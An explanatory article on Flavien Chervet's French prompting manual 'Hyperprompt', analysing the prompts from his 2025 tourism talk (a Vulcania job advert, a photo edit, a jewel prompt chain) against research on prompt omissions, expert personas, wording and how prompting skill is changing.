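# Flavien Chervet's "Hyperprompt" and an approach to prompting generative AI

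## The book, its author and its reception

*Hyperprompt* is a French-language manual on writing instructions for generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Its author, Flavien Chervet, is a French public speaker, entrepreneur and essayist. Éditions Nullius in verba, a Grenoble publisher that Chervet calls NIV for short, published the book in 2024. It is one of many how-to guides to prompting that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people outside AI research had heard of prompting before then.

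### Prompting and its manuals

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software adds one of the likelier candidates to the end and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. In slides for a teaching seminar at the University of Mons in Belgium, Viseur (2025) describes two stages in building such a model. Developers first train it on a vast body of data, much of it from the web, and then specialise it through further training, called fine-tuning. Viseur also distinguishes between the model (such as GPT-4o), the technical system around it (ChatGPT) and the application to which someone puts that system, which people often conflate in everyday speech.

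A prompt is the instruction, with any accompanying material, that a person gives a generative AI system. According to *L'art du prompt*, a guidance sheet on the Université de Bordeaux's teaching site, the word comes from computing, where it meant a system's command line. Prompting, or prompt engineering, is writing and revising prompts to get a wanted result. French speakers have turned the word into a verb, *prompter*.

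Wording matters because a basic language model has only its training and the prompt to work from. Someone who types "tell me about Mercury" may get the planet, the metal or the Roman god. If they add that the answer is for a chemistry class, the metal becomes far more probable, and if they also say that the pupils are twelve, the vocabulary should change too. None of this takes any code, which makes prompting attractive but also difficult, because ChatGPT had only an empty text box, without the menus that show a newcomer what a word processor does.

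OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *Le guide de l'IA générative*, a handbook for professionals by de Sousa Cardoso and Parise (2023), it reached 100 million users in 60 days, compared with 270 days for TikTok, 900 for Instagram and 3,600 for Netflix. The Netflix comparison is a little unfair, since Netflix charges a subscription and ChatGPT was free. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise also cite a 2022 Ipsos poll on whether products that use AI have more advantages than drawbacks, in which France was the most pessimistic of the countries they mention. They read this partly as healthy scepticism and partly as a possible sign that people misunderstood the technology's real risks and benefits. People who use a tool despite being wary of it are a good audience for explanatory books.

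Schools had to take a position on ChatGPT quickly. Sciences Po, the social science university in Paris, banned its use. Inffo Formation (2023), a magazine for the French training industry, quoted the author Jérémy Lamri, who thought the ban a gross error that would at best delay the inevitable. Lamri predicted that the best schools would rethink how they teach. By then Lamri had published a book on working in the age of generative AI, written with ChatGPT's help. It appeared on 15 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release.

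Lamri's subject was work in general. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise, whose handbook followed that autumn, gave prompt engineering a chapter of some eighteen pages. One of its headings contrasts the "Google reflex" with a new reflex for generative AI, and this contrast largely explains why people thought a manual was necessary. Twenty years of search engines had taught people to type two or three keywords to find a page that somebody had already written, but those keywords give a language model very little to continue from. This is in some tension with the handbook's introduction, where De Sousa Cardoso and Parise write that people no longer have to adapt to technology and that technology now adapts to them. The two claims can both be true up to a point, since ordinary language has replaced code but some wordings still work better than others.

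Publishers then released whole books on prompting. The publisher of *L'art du prompt pour les nuls*, a volume in the French *For Dummies* series, writes in its blurb that ChatGPT has brought generative AI into people's working and private lives, that they must master the prompt to get what they want from it, and that "prompt engineer" has become a fashionable occupation. The book offers recipes by type of content (text, image, sound, video, programming) and by sector.

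### The "reference manual"

Chervet gives publication details for *Hyperprompt* in *Intelligences numériques*, the slides of a talk he gave in October 2025. In a short biography on the last slide, he lists the book as "NIV 2024" and describes it as the "manuel français de reference sur le prompting" (the French reference manual on prompting).

That is the author's own description and should be weighed as such. A manual becomes a reference only when other people treat it as one, such as when teachers assign it or later writers feel obliged to cite it.

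Other French guides to prompting also appeared in 2024. In May, a Swiss university published Steiner's *Prompt Engineering avec ChatGPT*, a 62-page guide for teachers that readers can copy and share freely under a Creative Commons licence. Steiner made a smaller claim for his guide, describing it as a "première base" (a first foundation) for enriching and transforming readers' experience of education, rather than a technical manual. The paperback *Techniques pour améliorer ses prompts sur ChatGPT* followed on 25 September. It made much the same promise as the others, that people who learn to write good prompts will get the full potential out of the tool. A general manual in French by someone already known as a speaker on AI could well have stood out among these, but calling it "the" reference manual is a strong claim when most books in the field were about a year old.

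Prompting manuals also risked going out of date quickly, as de Sousa Cardoso and Parise openly admitted. They wanted their book to be useful and not already obsolete when it came out, but new models and tools were appearing, as they put it, every day. They therefore provided a website with updates, corrections and step-by-step guides to the main tools, which readers could reach through a code in the printed book. The seller of *Techniques pour améliorer ses prompts sur ChatGPT* labels it "edition 2024". *Hyperprompt* has a website too, but Chervet gives all his books a site, so this does not necessarily mean that he updates the text. A manual printed in 2024 could cover only the systems of that year, which have since changed a great deal.

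### The author

Chervet was born in 1993. *Hyperprompt* is the only practical book among the four on his own list, all published by NIV. *Hypercreation* (2023) is an essay on AI and creativity. The comic book *HELO* and *Hyperarme*, a 322-page essay on the geopolitics of AI, followed *Hyperprompt* in 2025. Both deal with superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at practically every intellectual task. Chervet is thus mainly an essayist on large themes, and he calls himself a poet, digital artist and entrepreneur.

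In *Hyperarme*, Chervet presents humanity with a choice between two models for developing AI. The first is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and following it would make AI the most dangerous weapon of mass destruction in history. The second is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded together, and following it would make AI the occasion for the greatest international cooperation in history. At stake is whether people keep control of AI. Governments paid for and directed both projects, however, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The book has little to do with how to phrase a request to a chatbot, but it shows that Chervet's interest in AI extends well beyond office productivity.

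His other activities are closer to the manual. Chervet founded a company called Studio Entremondes and co-founded IRIIG, a private school where he is director of innovation. CARA's *IRIIG*, a profile on the site of a French industry cluster, gives the school's full name as International Research Institute for Innovation & Growth, but describes a place that trains people and advises organisations on innovation and on changing their business models. In its entry for Transition Forum (2023), a conference, the school presents itself as the first devoted entirely to the management of innovation and impact, and says it bases its teaching on "the only non-perishable skill", the ability to keep learning throughout life. That is a sensible aim for a school, but it suggests that prompting is a perishable skill, since it is a technique for getting results from particular machines at a particular time.

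Chervet also leads two groups that hold public meetings on AI, one in Paris and one in Lyon. One group's web address contains the word "prompting", so he probably covered the subject with live audiences as well as in writing. Running these meetings gives him the chance to see where beginners go wrong, which is a real qualification for writing a manual. He also has a commercial interest, since he tells audiences that prompting is a key skill for every occupation and has a manual on it to sell them. His advice may still be good, but readers have reason to want evidence for it from someone who isn't selling it.

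The same question of independence comes up with the publisher. *Hyperarme* appeared in "Les Artifices de la Création", a series NIV started in 2023, and according to the book's library record, Chervet is the series coordinator. A series editor normally chooses the manuscripts and asks for changes, so when the editor is also the author, that check is lost unless someone else at the press takes it over.

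*Hyperprompt* may belong to the series. *Hyperarme* is numbered A3.5, which suggests that other volumes came before it, and Chervet had published two earlier books with NIV, both with titles on the same pattern. It is reasonable to guess that the manual is one of those volumes. If so, a buyer can infer less than usual from the publisher's name about whether an outsider judged the text before it went to print. Many good books have been published this way, particularly by small presses.

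### Reception

Searches found no press reviews of *Hyperprompt*, interviews about it, reader ratings, sales figures or courses that use it. They also found no subtitle, ISBN, page count or price. The searches did not cover the French national library's catalogue, the publisher's site or the book's own site, so the missing information doesn't show whether the book succeeded or failed.

There is more evidence of Chervet's general standing. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise thank him in the acknowledgements of their handbook, along with Giada Pistilli and Fabien Zaccari, as one of the outside experts with whom they had exchanged views. Their publisher, De Boeck Supérieur, is an established Belgian house with no visible connection to NIV. The handbook, a professional guide to generative AI with a chapter on prompting, reached the French national library in October 2023. De Sousa Cardoso and Parise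 therefore thought Chervet worth consulting by that autumn, but they can't have been reacting to *Hyperprompt*, which came out the following year. They don't say what they discussed with him, so there is little basis for crediting him with anything in their chapter on prompting.

Two public bodies have also taken some notice of his work. The French defence ministry's digital library has a catalogue entry for *Hyperarme*, with "military applications" of AI among its subject headings. The entry may reflect the book's subject as much as its quality, since a defence library has an obvious reason to want a book on AI as a weapon, whoever wrote it. The regional tourism board of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes keeps the slides of the October 2025 talk on its website for professionals. This is modest recognition, but tourism professionals are much closer than defence librarians to the readers a general prompting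 manual should reach, who have a job to do and no particular interest in how a language model works.

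## How Chervet builds a prompt

Searches found no table of contents, extract or publisher's description of *Hyperprompt*, so the book's methods and Chervet's names for them remain unknown. The closest substitute is his October 2025 talk, in which he showed complete prompts on slides. Any reconstruction of his method has to rely on those slides, which show how he prompted for one audience a year after the book came out.

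That audience worked in tourism. Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes Tourisme's *Programme Sommets du Tourisme 2025* (2025) lists a ninety-minute session on AI and the future of tourism for the morning of 7 October. The programme doesn't name the speakers, but the board also keeps Chervet's slides, so this was probably his session. He gave three demonstrations: a job advert, an edited photograph and a jewel. The slides contain his prompts, but not the answers or his reasons for wording the prompts as he did. The explanations below of what each part is for and where it can go wrong are therefore based on how such systems work, and Chervet might explain his choices differently.

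### The job advert

Chervet begins with a single sentence asking for a *fiche de poste* to find an innovation project manager. It gives the model a job title but not the employer, sector, town, duties or level of experience, so the model can only fill these in with whatever is most common in texts of this kind, or leave blanks for the user. The type of document is also unclear. In French personnel departments, a *fiche de poste* is normally the internal document that sets out someone's duties, while recruiters publish an *offre d'emploi*. Chervet's sentence mentions finding someone, which suggests recruitment, but a dry internal list of duties would be a fair answer to it.

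His second version is more than ten times as long. It opens with a role instruction, which tells the model to be an expert in human resources and employer branding (how a company presents itself to potential employees) who writes clear, original job descriptions with the right amount of humour and eye-catching phrases. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Générer un prompt efficace*, a role sets the expected level of expertise and steers the vocabulary and stance of the answer. It does this by making the kind of text a good recruiter would write a more probable continuation. The role also clears up the ambiguity of *fiche de poste*, because asking for humour suggests a job advert rather than an internal list of duties. But it contains no facts about the job, so a hotel could use the same three sentences to recruit a night porter.

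The context comes next and gives the facts. The user is head of human resources at Vulcania, a theme park about volcanoes in the Auvergne, and is hiring an innovation project manager in Clermont-Ferrand. The recruit should be creative and experienced, and should know generative AI tools and prompt engineering. They will create new attractions and speed up the staff's move to digital tools. Without these facts, the model could have described the same job at a bank or a car-parts factory. The context is the part of the long prompt most worth writing if a user has time for only one.

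However, errors in the context carry over into the answer. Vulcania is in Saint-Ours-les-Roches, about 15 kilometres outside Clermont-Ferrand. Chervet may have named Clermont-Ferrand only because recruiters often give the nearest city. But with nothing in the prompt to indicate otherwise, the model's answer could easily place the job in the city itself, a difference that would matter to a candidate without a car.

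In the second version, Chervet asks again for a *fiche de poste* to find this person, in nearly the same words, then adds four instructions under the heading "Méthode". Only one describes a procedure, which is to start by taking information and phrases from a page on Vulcania's website about its social and environmental policy. The other three describe the result, which should contain a surprising metaphor, some humour and a great deal of detail.

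Sending the model to the employer's own page is a good idea, because it easily supplies the organisation's pet phrases, which are nearly impossible to guess. Vulcania's *Politique RSE 2026* (2026), a policy statement issued after the talk, suggests what the page might have offered. The park wants its staff to live by the "4 S" (smiling, helpful, serious and supportive, which all begin with S in French), and its motto is learning while having fun. It also has a sustainability label for the leisure industry and has committed to hiring and retaining disabled people. A recruiter could use any of this, but the statement doesn't cover pay, type of contract or the duties of a particular post.

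This makes the last instruction, to be very thorough, risky. Chervet's prompt doesn't mention salary, contract, hours, start date, line manager or how to apply. A model told to be thorough without these facts may leave gaps for the user to fill, but it may also make up plausible details that the user then has to catch. The Université de Bordeaux guidance instead recommends limiting the length of answers.

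A real head of human resources would have many of the missing facts on file. Vulcania's *Bienvenue dans la team 2026* (2026), a booklet for new staff, mentions free parking, canteen meals at €2.60, company health cover, holiday vouchers, a car-sharing scheme and the collective agreement that applies to the park's employees. Chervet asks for humour twice, but pasting a page of this booklet into the prompt would probably improve the advert more.

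Asking for a surprising metaphor has a different problem, because the most likely metaphor for a job at a volcano park is a volcano. Vulcania already calls its team "volcanique" in the booklet's welcome message. The word "surprising" may lead the model to a slightly less obvious metaphor, but a user who wants a surprise would do better to rule out volcanoes, or to ask for ten metaphors and choose one.

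The chatbot can also fail to read the web page. Viseur lists three ways to give ChatGPT a text (pasting it, attaching a file or adding a link) and treats web search as a separate setting that may be on or off. If the chatbot doesn't open Chervet's link, it still has the address, which includes the park's name and the French abbreviation for corporate social responsibility. From that alone it can write a convincing paragraph about respect for nature and local partners, so the user may never notice that it didn't read the page. Pasting the text avoids the problem, and so does asking the chatbot to quote a few phrases from the page before it starts writing.

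Chervet's structure of role, context, task and instructions on form is very common in French guides, though his taste for jokes and metaphors may be distinctive. Cnam, a Paris institution for adult education, lists context, role, mission and constraints in its sheet for trainers, *Comment rédiger un prompt efficace* (2025). Viseur teaches a version called ACTIF, for action, context, tone, identity and format. Cavazza (2025) explains when to use each of several such structures in *Le B-A BA du prompt pour maîtriser l'IA*.

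Chervet also changed everything at once between the demonstration's short prompt and its long one, so even if the second answer was much better, the audience couldn't tell whether the role, the facts or the web page had improved it.

### The photograph

For his second demonstration, Chervet used one line of ordinary French to ask an image editor to add a hotel complex at the end of the path, perfectly integrated into the landscape. The prompt includes no role, method or background information. It can be this short because the photograph supplies the context. The path shows where the hotel should go, and the surroundings limit what would look right there. The hotel's size, materials and style remain open, which is fine for a first sketch, though an architect or a planning officer would need to say more.

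### The jewel

Chervet bills the third demonstration as a unique jewel in five minutes. It is a prompt chain, a series of prompts in which each step uses the output of an earlier one. The chain ends with a web page that shows a picture of the jewel, plays music written for it and presents it in a short text.

In the first prompt, Chervet asks the model to act as a great jeweller known for original and fascinating pieces. It must name four artists whose work is very far from jewellery, with colourful, graphic, pure and abstract styles, and propose one jewel inspired by each. This is a more promising route to originality than the surprising metaphor. A model asked simply for a bold jewel will tend towards the kind people usually call bold. An artist from another field gives it a second set of shapes and colours to work with, and fewer people have written about the combination.

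Chervet also insists that the artists be new to the jewellery world, and the model may well get this wrong. His other criteria point towards well-known abstract artists, whom jewellers also know. Alexander Calder, whose mobiles fit the description, made jewellery for much of his life. A designer who needed something new to jewellery would have to check the model's suggestions separately.

The user then picks a favorite from the four concepts, and the second prompt starts by keeping "concept X", where X stands for that choice. This short reference works because the chatbot sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so the description of the jewel is already in the text that the model continues. In a new conversation, the same prompt would have no concept to refer to.

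The choice of concept matters more than any other in the chain because every later prompt elaborates it, yet the user makes it from a few lines of text, before any picture exists. No later prompt covers whether a jeweller could make the piece, what it would cost or whether anyone could wear it, and the slides show no step for going back. The Université de Bordeaux advises users to tell a chatbot when it has made a mistake and what is wrong. A simple precaution in this chain would be to take two concepts as far as the picture and then drop one.

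In the rest of the second prompt, Chervet tells the model to turn the concept into instructions for an image generator. The model must write one English sentence of visual keywords, including the artist's name, and end it with the fixed list "black background, hyperrealistic, highly detailed, volumetric light". Volumetric light means light in visible beams, as in a dusty room. Chervet then gives the model a sample output to copy, which describes earrings inspired by the northern lights. In Viseur's terms, this is a one-shot prompt, while the job advert was zero-shot because it contained no example.

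A worked example conveys form efficiently. Chervet's line about the earrings shows how long the sentence should be, how concrete the keywords should be and how to separate them, which would be tedious to spell out. But the model may also copy the example's faults. This one lacks the artist's name and black background that Chervet's instructions call for, so the model could follow either the instructions or the example. The example also leaves some details undecided, such as "pear or marquise cuts", which the image generator then has to settle.

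At this point, a language model is writing a prompt for an image generator. This makes sense because most people have never heard of volumetric light or a marquise cut, and the language model can produce many such terms. It fills in a sentence template that Chervet supplies, so a user could keep the template and replace the jewel with a perfume bottle or a lamp. But users who don't read English well can't easily check the sentence before they paste it into the image generator.

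The wording also has to suit the generator, and the slides don't name one. Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes Tourisme's *JOT Atelier 7 Intelligence Artificielle*, the slides of a July 2025 workshop, suggests Firefly, Midjourney, Flux Pro and Imagen 4 for pictures. People who used the early image generators often wrote strings of keywords with endings like Chervet's, but many newer generators work well with normal sentences, such as the one he used to add the hotel. Poirier's *Comment faire générer son prompt*, a practical sheet on having an AI write one's prompts, deals with this more carefully. Its template requires the model to explain how its prompt is specific to the user's intended AI system and to ask whether the user wants a version for another. Chervet's template would need at least the name of the generator.

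Including the artist's name can also cause problems. Some image services refuse to imitate living artists, and a picture that closely copies someone's style may be awkward to sell. Chervet may have discussed this, since a later slide is headed "La place de l'authenticité" (the place of authenticity), but there is no text under the heading.

Chervet has already decided that the music will be an elegant, poetic opera with piano. The language model only has to complete a sentence in English. The sentence must begin with "An opera", describe a musical style that fits the look of the jewel, and end with "about" and the theme of the lyrics. The user then gives this sentence to a music generator. The fixed pattern keeps the model from adding explanations that the music generator might treat as part of the request, but it also leaves very little room to describe the jewel. Chervet's example is an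 opera "with elegant piano melodies about jewels and art", which would fit any jewel, so a model that copied it closely would include nothing about the artist or the concept.

The last prompt is the most exact. Chervet asks for the code for a French-language web page for desktop computers, with a dark grey background, margins of 10 per cent and two columns. The left column holds the picture, at 70 per cent, and an audio player. The right column holds the jewel's name in large letters, a poetic text for the model to write, a box for the visitor's email address and a button. He still asks for the page to be modern and beautiful, which is a matter of taste, but anyone can check most of the other requirements at a glance. Given a vague request, the model could have produced any of thousands of common layouts.

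The page loads the picture and the music from two files, bijou.png and musique.mp3. The user has to save them under exactly these names, normally in the same folder as the page, or the picture won't appear and the music won't play. The file names are also all that the language model receives of the finished picture and music, because no prompt in the slides has the user share either one with it. It writes the presentation from the concept it proposed at the start. If the image generator has turned a brooch into a pendant, or made the stones green instead of violet, the poetic description on the page won't match the picture. Uploading the picture before asking for the text would prevent this.

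The email box has a more practical defect. Chervet asks only for HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance. They can display a box and a button, but storing the addresses requires a program or an outside service to receive them. Without one, the page could look finished but lose the address of everyone who signed up to hear more about the jewel.

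## Whether the method works and who needs the skill

Chervet introduced the job advert with a slide that calls prompting "une nouvelle compétence clé pour tous les métiers" (a new key skill for every occupation). The best argument for this is that no model, however good, can supply facts that its user leaves out and nobody has published. A better model would write a better advert for an innovation project manager, but the user would still have to tell it that the employer is a volcano park and what the job pays. Usually only the person doing the work can supply such facts and say what they want.

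The demonstration doesn't test the claim, because Chervet changed everything at once and the slides don't show the results. A proper test would remove one part of the long prompt at a time and generate many adverts from each version, since the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Recruiters would then rate the adverts without knowing which prompt produced each one. Searches found no such experiment on job adverts, but researchers have tested most of the prompt's parts on other tasks.

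### Leaving things out

The test closest to Chervet's example is in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where one of the three tasks was to write product descriptions for online shopping. The researchers drew up 20 possible requirements for each task and wrote prompts that each stated half of them. They then checked the answers of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. When a prompt omitted a requirement, the models' success at meeting it fell by 22.6 per cent on average, but in 41.1 per cent of cases they still met it almost every time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

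A model will therefore probably give a job advert sensible headings even if nobody asks for them. Yang and colleagues tested instructions, though, and facts are harder to guess. A model may well guess that an advert should mention the salary, but it cannot work out the amount. So their figure of 41.1 per cent is far too high for the details about Vulcania.

Putting everything into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. The models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when each prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o's figure fell to 85 per cent and Llama's to 79.7. Some requirements conflicted, but the models met others less often for no obvious reason. Chervet's long prompt contains fewer than ten requirements for the text, so it probably isn't overloaded, though "very thorough" and "grabs attention at once" are in tension.

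Yang and colleagues also think omissions matter less to ordinary users than to developers. A developer's prompt has to work for thousands of customers, but an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory answer and can keep asking until they get it. A head of human resources who receives an advert for the wrong sector can say so in the next message. Chervet's one-sentence prompt is therefore a better start than the contrast on his slides suggests.

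This remedy depends on the user noticing what is wrong, which is easy with a one-page advert and much harder with a long research report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long answer. They first looked at how three junior researchers had reworded their questions over two weeks. In the 176 cases where the final question added something, the first attempt most often lacked scope, such as a period, place or population (45 per cent). It lacked precise terms in 37 per cent of cases and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent.

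Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets and marked each answer against the complete question. Removing the scope or replacing a precise term with a vague one lowered scores substantially in most comparisons. Removing preferences usually lowered them less, often by too little to be statistically significant. The agents' sources supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that information was missing, and they seldom asked the user for it.

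In the job advert, the employer, place and duties are the scope, and the humour and surprising metaphor are preferences. The experiment suggests writing down the scope first. The ranking may not fully apply here, because Wen and colleagues scored how well the answers covered a research question, and tone matters much more in an advert.

Agents that carry out tasks run into different problems depending on what is missing from their instructions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), an unclear or missing goal lowered the share of tasks they completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear or missing context mainly made them use more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), an average of 66,600 more, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible data sources. When the instructions omitted a constraint, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed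 run broke the constraint. An agent with web access could probably find Vulcania's environmental policy without Chervet's link. But if the user forgot to mention a limit on the advert's length, the finished text might show no sign of a problem.

### The role instruction

The evidence for telling the model to be an expert is weaker than the evidence for giving it facts. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five on six qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. A simple line like "You are an expert economist" raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy hardly changed, and the overall average fell from 4.39 to 4.37. More detailed roles,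 which software chose to suit each question, increased both the gain in depth and the loss of clarity.

Detailed, well-matched roles helped slightly when people wanted advice, particularly in medicine and psychology, but plain prompts did better when they wanted an explanation. A job advert is neither, but the loss of clarity should still worry a recruiter, since candidates don't want an advert that reads like a personnel manual. Chervet partly guards against this by including "clear" in the role.

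In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 roles on six openly available models. Their tests were closer to the advert because they included writing tasks. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, even the shortest expert roles reduced accuracy from 71.6 to 68 per cent, and the longest reduced it to 66.3. But long roles improved the marks for writing, role-play and extracting information. In one example, a model had to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. With a writing role, it added a subject line and a list of specific points to comment on, and its mark rose from seven to nine out of ten.

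This gives some support to Chervet's use of a role, since he wants a particular style and isn't asking the model to recall facts. If the same user wanted to know the legal limit on a trial period, the experiment suggests it would be better to drop the human resources expert and just ask the question. However, two of the six models had learned from the worked solutions of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. On those two, roles tended to lower the marks for writing, and an expert role did no better than an irrelevant one. Many current systems also reason before they answer, although they are far more capable than the small models in this study, so it is uncertain whether a role would improve a job advert today.

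Advice from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has shifted in the same direction as these results. An older Anthropic page said that giving the model a role could significantly improve its performance on complex legal or financial work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still recommends a role and says that even one sentence makes a difference, but it now describes the benefit as focusing the model's behaviour and tone.

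### Wording and examples

Some popular advice concerns wording, such as whether to say "please". In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each for every version of the prompt. On individual questions, the choice between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 60 points, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it. Across all the questions, the differences nearly disappeared. Someone who tried both wordings on one question could easily become convinced of a rule that doesn't exist. Judging a prompting method from a single demonstration carries the same risk.

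An instruction on format had a steadier effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the line that told the models how to phrase their answer, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The number of questions the models got right most of the time did not clearly change, so the line seems to have made them more consistent but not more knowledgeable. Consistency matters little for a single advert, but more in a prompt chain like Chervet's, where the next program needs a sentence of a particular form.

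Chervet also uses worked examples for this in the jewellery chain, and Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Chervet's prompts give just one example, but Anthropic recommends several varied ones so that the model doesn't copy accidental features.

Anthropic's guide suggests a simpler way to test a whole prompt, by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task and seeing whether they would be confused. A colleague could write something usable from Chervet's long prompt, but would soon ask about pay and the type of contract. The guide also recommends giving the reason for an instruction, so that the model can apply it to cases the user didn't mention. Chervet asks for humour without saying whom it should attract, and adding that the advert should reach creative people who ignore ordinary job adverts would give the model more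 guidance. Anthropic is giving advice about its own products, and the guide includes few measurements, but the company has good reason to want its customers to get good results.

### Profession, skill and technique

People who disagree about prompting are often discussing different claims. One is that prompting is a profession, another is that most workers need the skill, and a third is that prompting techniques will stay useful as models improve.

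The case for prompt engineering as a profession looks weakest. In *Non, nous n'avons pas de prompt engineer* (2026), an opinion piece on the French business site Journal du Net, Paul-Antoine Tual argues that the market created a profession where it should have spread a skill. His main evidence is that US searches for "prompt engineer" on the job site Indeed rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million in April, then fell to between 20 and 30. Tual points out that this measures what job seekers typed, not what employers advertised. The figures show a short-lived craze among candidates, but they don't show how many such jobs existed or what happened in France. Tual also has a commercial interest in the argument, since he describes turning down clients who want a prompt engineer and proposing an alternative.

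*Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026), an item in the French programmers' magazine *Programmez!*, reports with some irritation that the job title still appears in a survey of AI occupations by the firm Silkhom. There was once a reasonable argument for the job. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes models as so sensitive to small details that someone skilled in coaxing them should work alongside experts in the subject. That still makes some sense for a company that builds one prompt into a product for thousands of customers, but little for a single job advert, where the head of human resources is already the expert. Chervet's own example fits Tual's view well, because Vulcania is recruiting a project manager who knows how to prompt, not a prompt engineer.

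Tual and Chervet can therefore agree that prompting is a skill. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in companies, calls competent prompting a baseline skill for anyone who works with language models, but also objects that "mythology sells courses". Its claim about who needs the skill is easier to defend than Chervet's "every occupation", since a roofer may use a chatbot for quotes and letters, but prompting is hardly a key skill for repairing a roof.

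People may not need a manual to learn this skill. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture with either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. The DALL-E 3 group produced closer copies. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 gave about half of the improvement. The other half came from how the DALL-E 3 group changed their prompts in response to the better system. They wrote 24 per cent more than the DALL-E 2 group and built on earlier attempts, all by trial and error within a 25-minute session. The total improvement was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but people of all skill levels adapted.

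Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model in which skill still helps as the technology improves, but helps less. The quality of a result is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the capacity of the AI, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on the prompt. A user who weighs quality against effort by maximizing Q − kx, where k is the weight given to each unit of effort, ends up with a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If k is 0.1, doubling a user's skill from 0.5 to 1 raises quality from 0.6 to 0.8 with a weak AI (θ = 0.5), but only from 0.8 to 0.9 with a stronger one (θ = 1). The experiment agreed with this prediction, since the better image generator narrowed the gap between strong and weak users.

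A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts, which reduced the newer system's advantage by 58 per cent. GPT-4 often added unwanted details or changed the meaning. Chervet also has a language model write the image prompt for the jewel. The risk is smaller in his case because the user can read the prompt before using it and isn't trying to match an existing picture. Both image generators date from 2023 or earlier, and a current language model would probably rewrite prompts better than GPT-4 did.

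As systems take on longer tasks, the skill may change. *IA : la fin programmée des prompts, vraiment ?* (2026), an article on the French news site Atlantico, says the hard part is knowing what to ask, setting limits for the AI and keeping one's own judgement. Managers do much of this when they delegate work, and people can learn it without studying prompts.

Particular techniques go out of date much faster. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that examples with written-out reasoning raised accuracy from 5.8 to 77.5 per cent on one test. Asking a model to reason step by step became standard advice, but by 2026 the results depended heavily on the model. At one level of the spatial reasoning test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), this instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2 to 42.7 per cent and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's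 by 15.6 points. The newest Claude models automatically adjust how much they reason. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, asking that model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has also removed over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Giving examples of how to use tools was once its first rule, but the examples turned out to restrict the newer models. Coding tests can't settle how to write a job advert, but they do show that a long prompt can stop being useful. The Fable 5 guide warns that instructions written for earlier models can lower the quality of the results, although it still recommends that users explain the larger task, whom it is for and what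 those people need.

Stating what matters also protects users when a model changes without their knowledge. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that large drops in how well they met a requirement were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't state it. For example, when prompts didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce them between two 2024 versions.

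Some teaching materials already allow for this. *Les prompts sont un point de départ, pas des recettes à suivre* ("Prompts are a starting point, not recipes to follow"), a 2026 interview on the French education site Le Café pédagogique, presents a book by Mickaël Bertrand, a history and geography teacher in Dijon. The book contains forty sheets for pupils aged about 13 to 18. Each sheet combines a need at school with a learning strategy and a prompt the pupil can adapt. If a new model makes a prompt obsolete, the pupil still has the learning strategy and can write another prompt.
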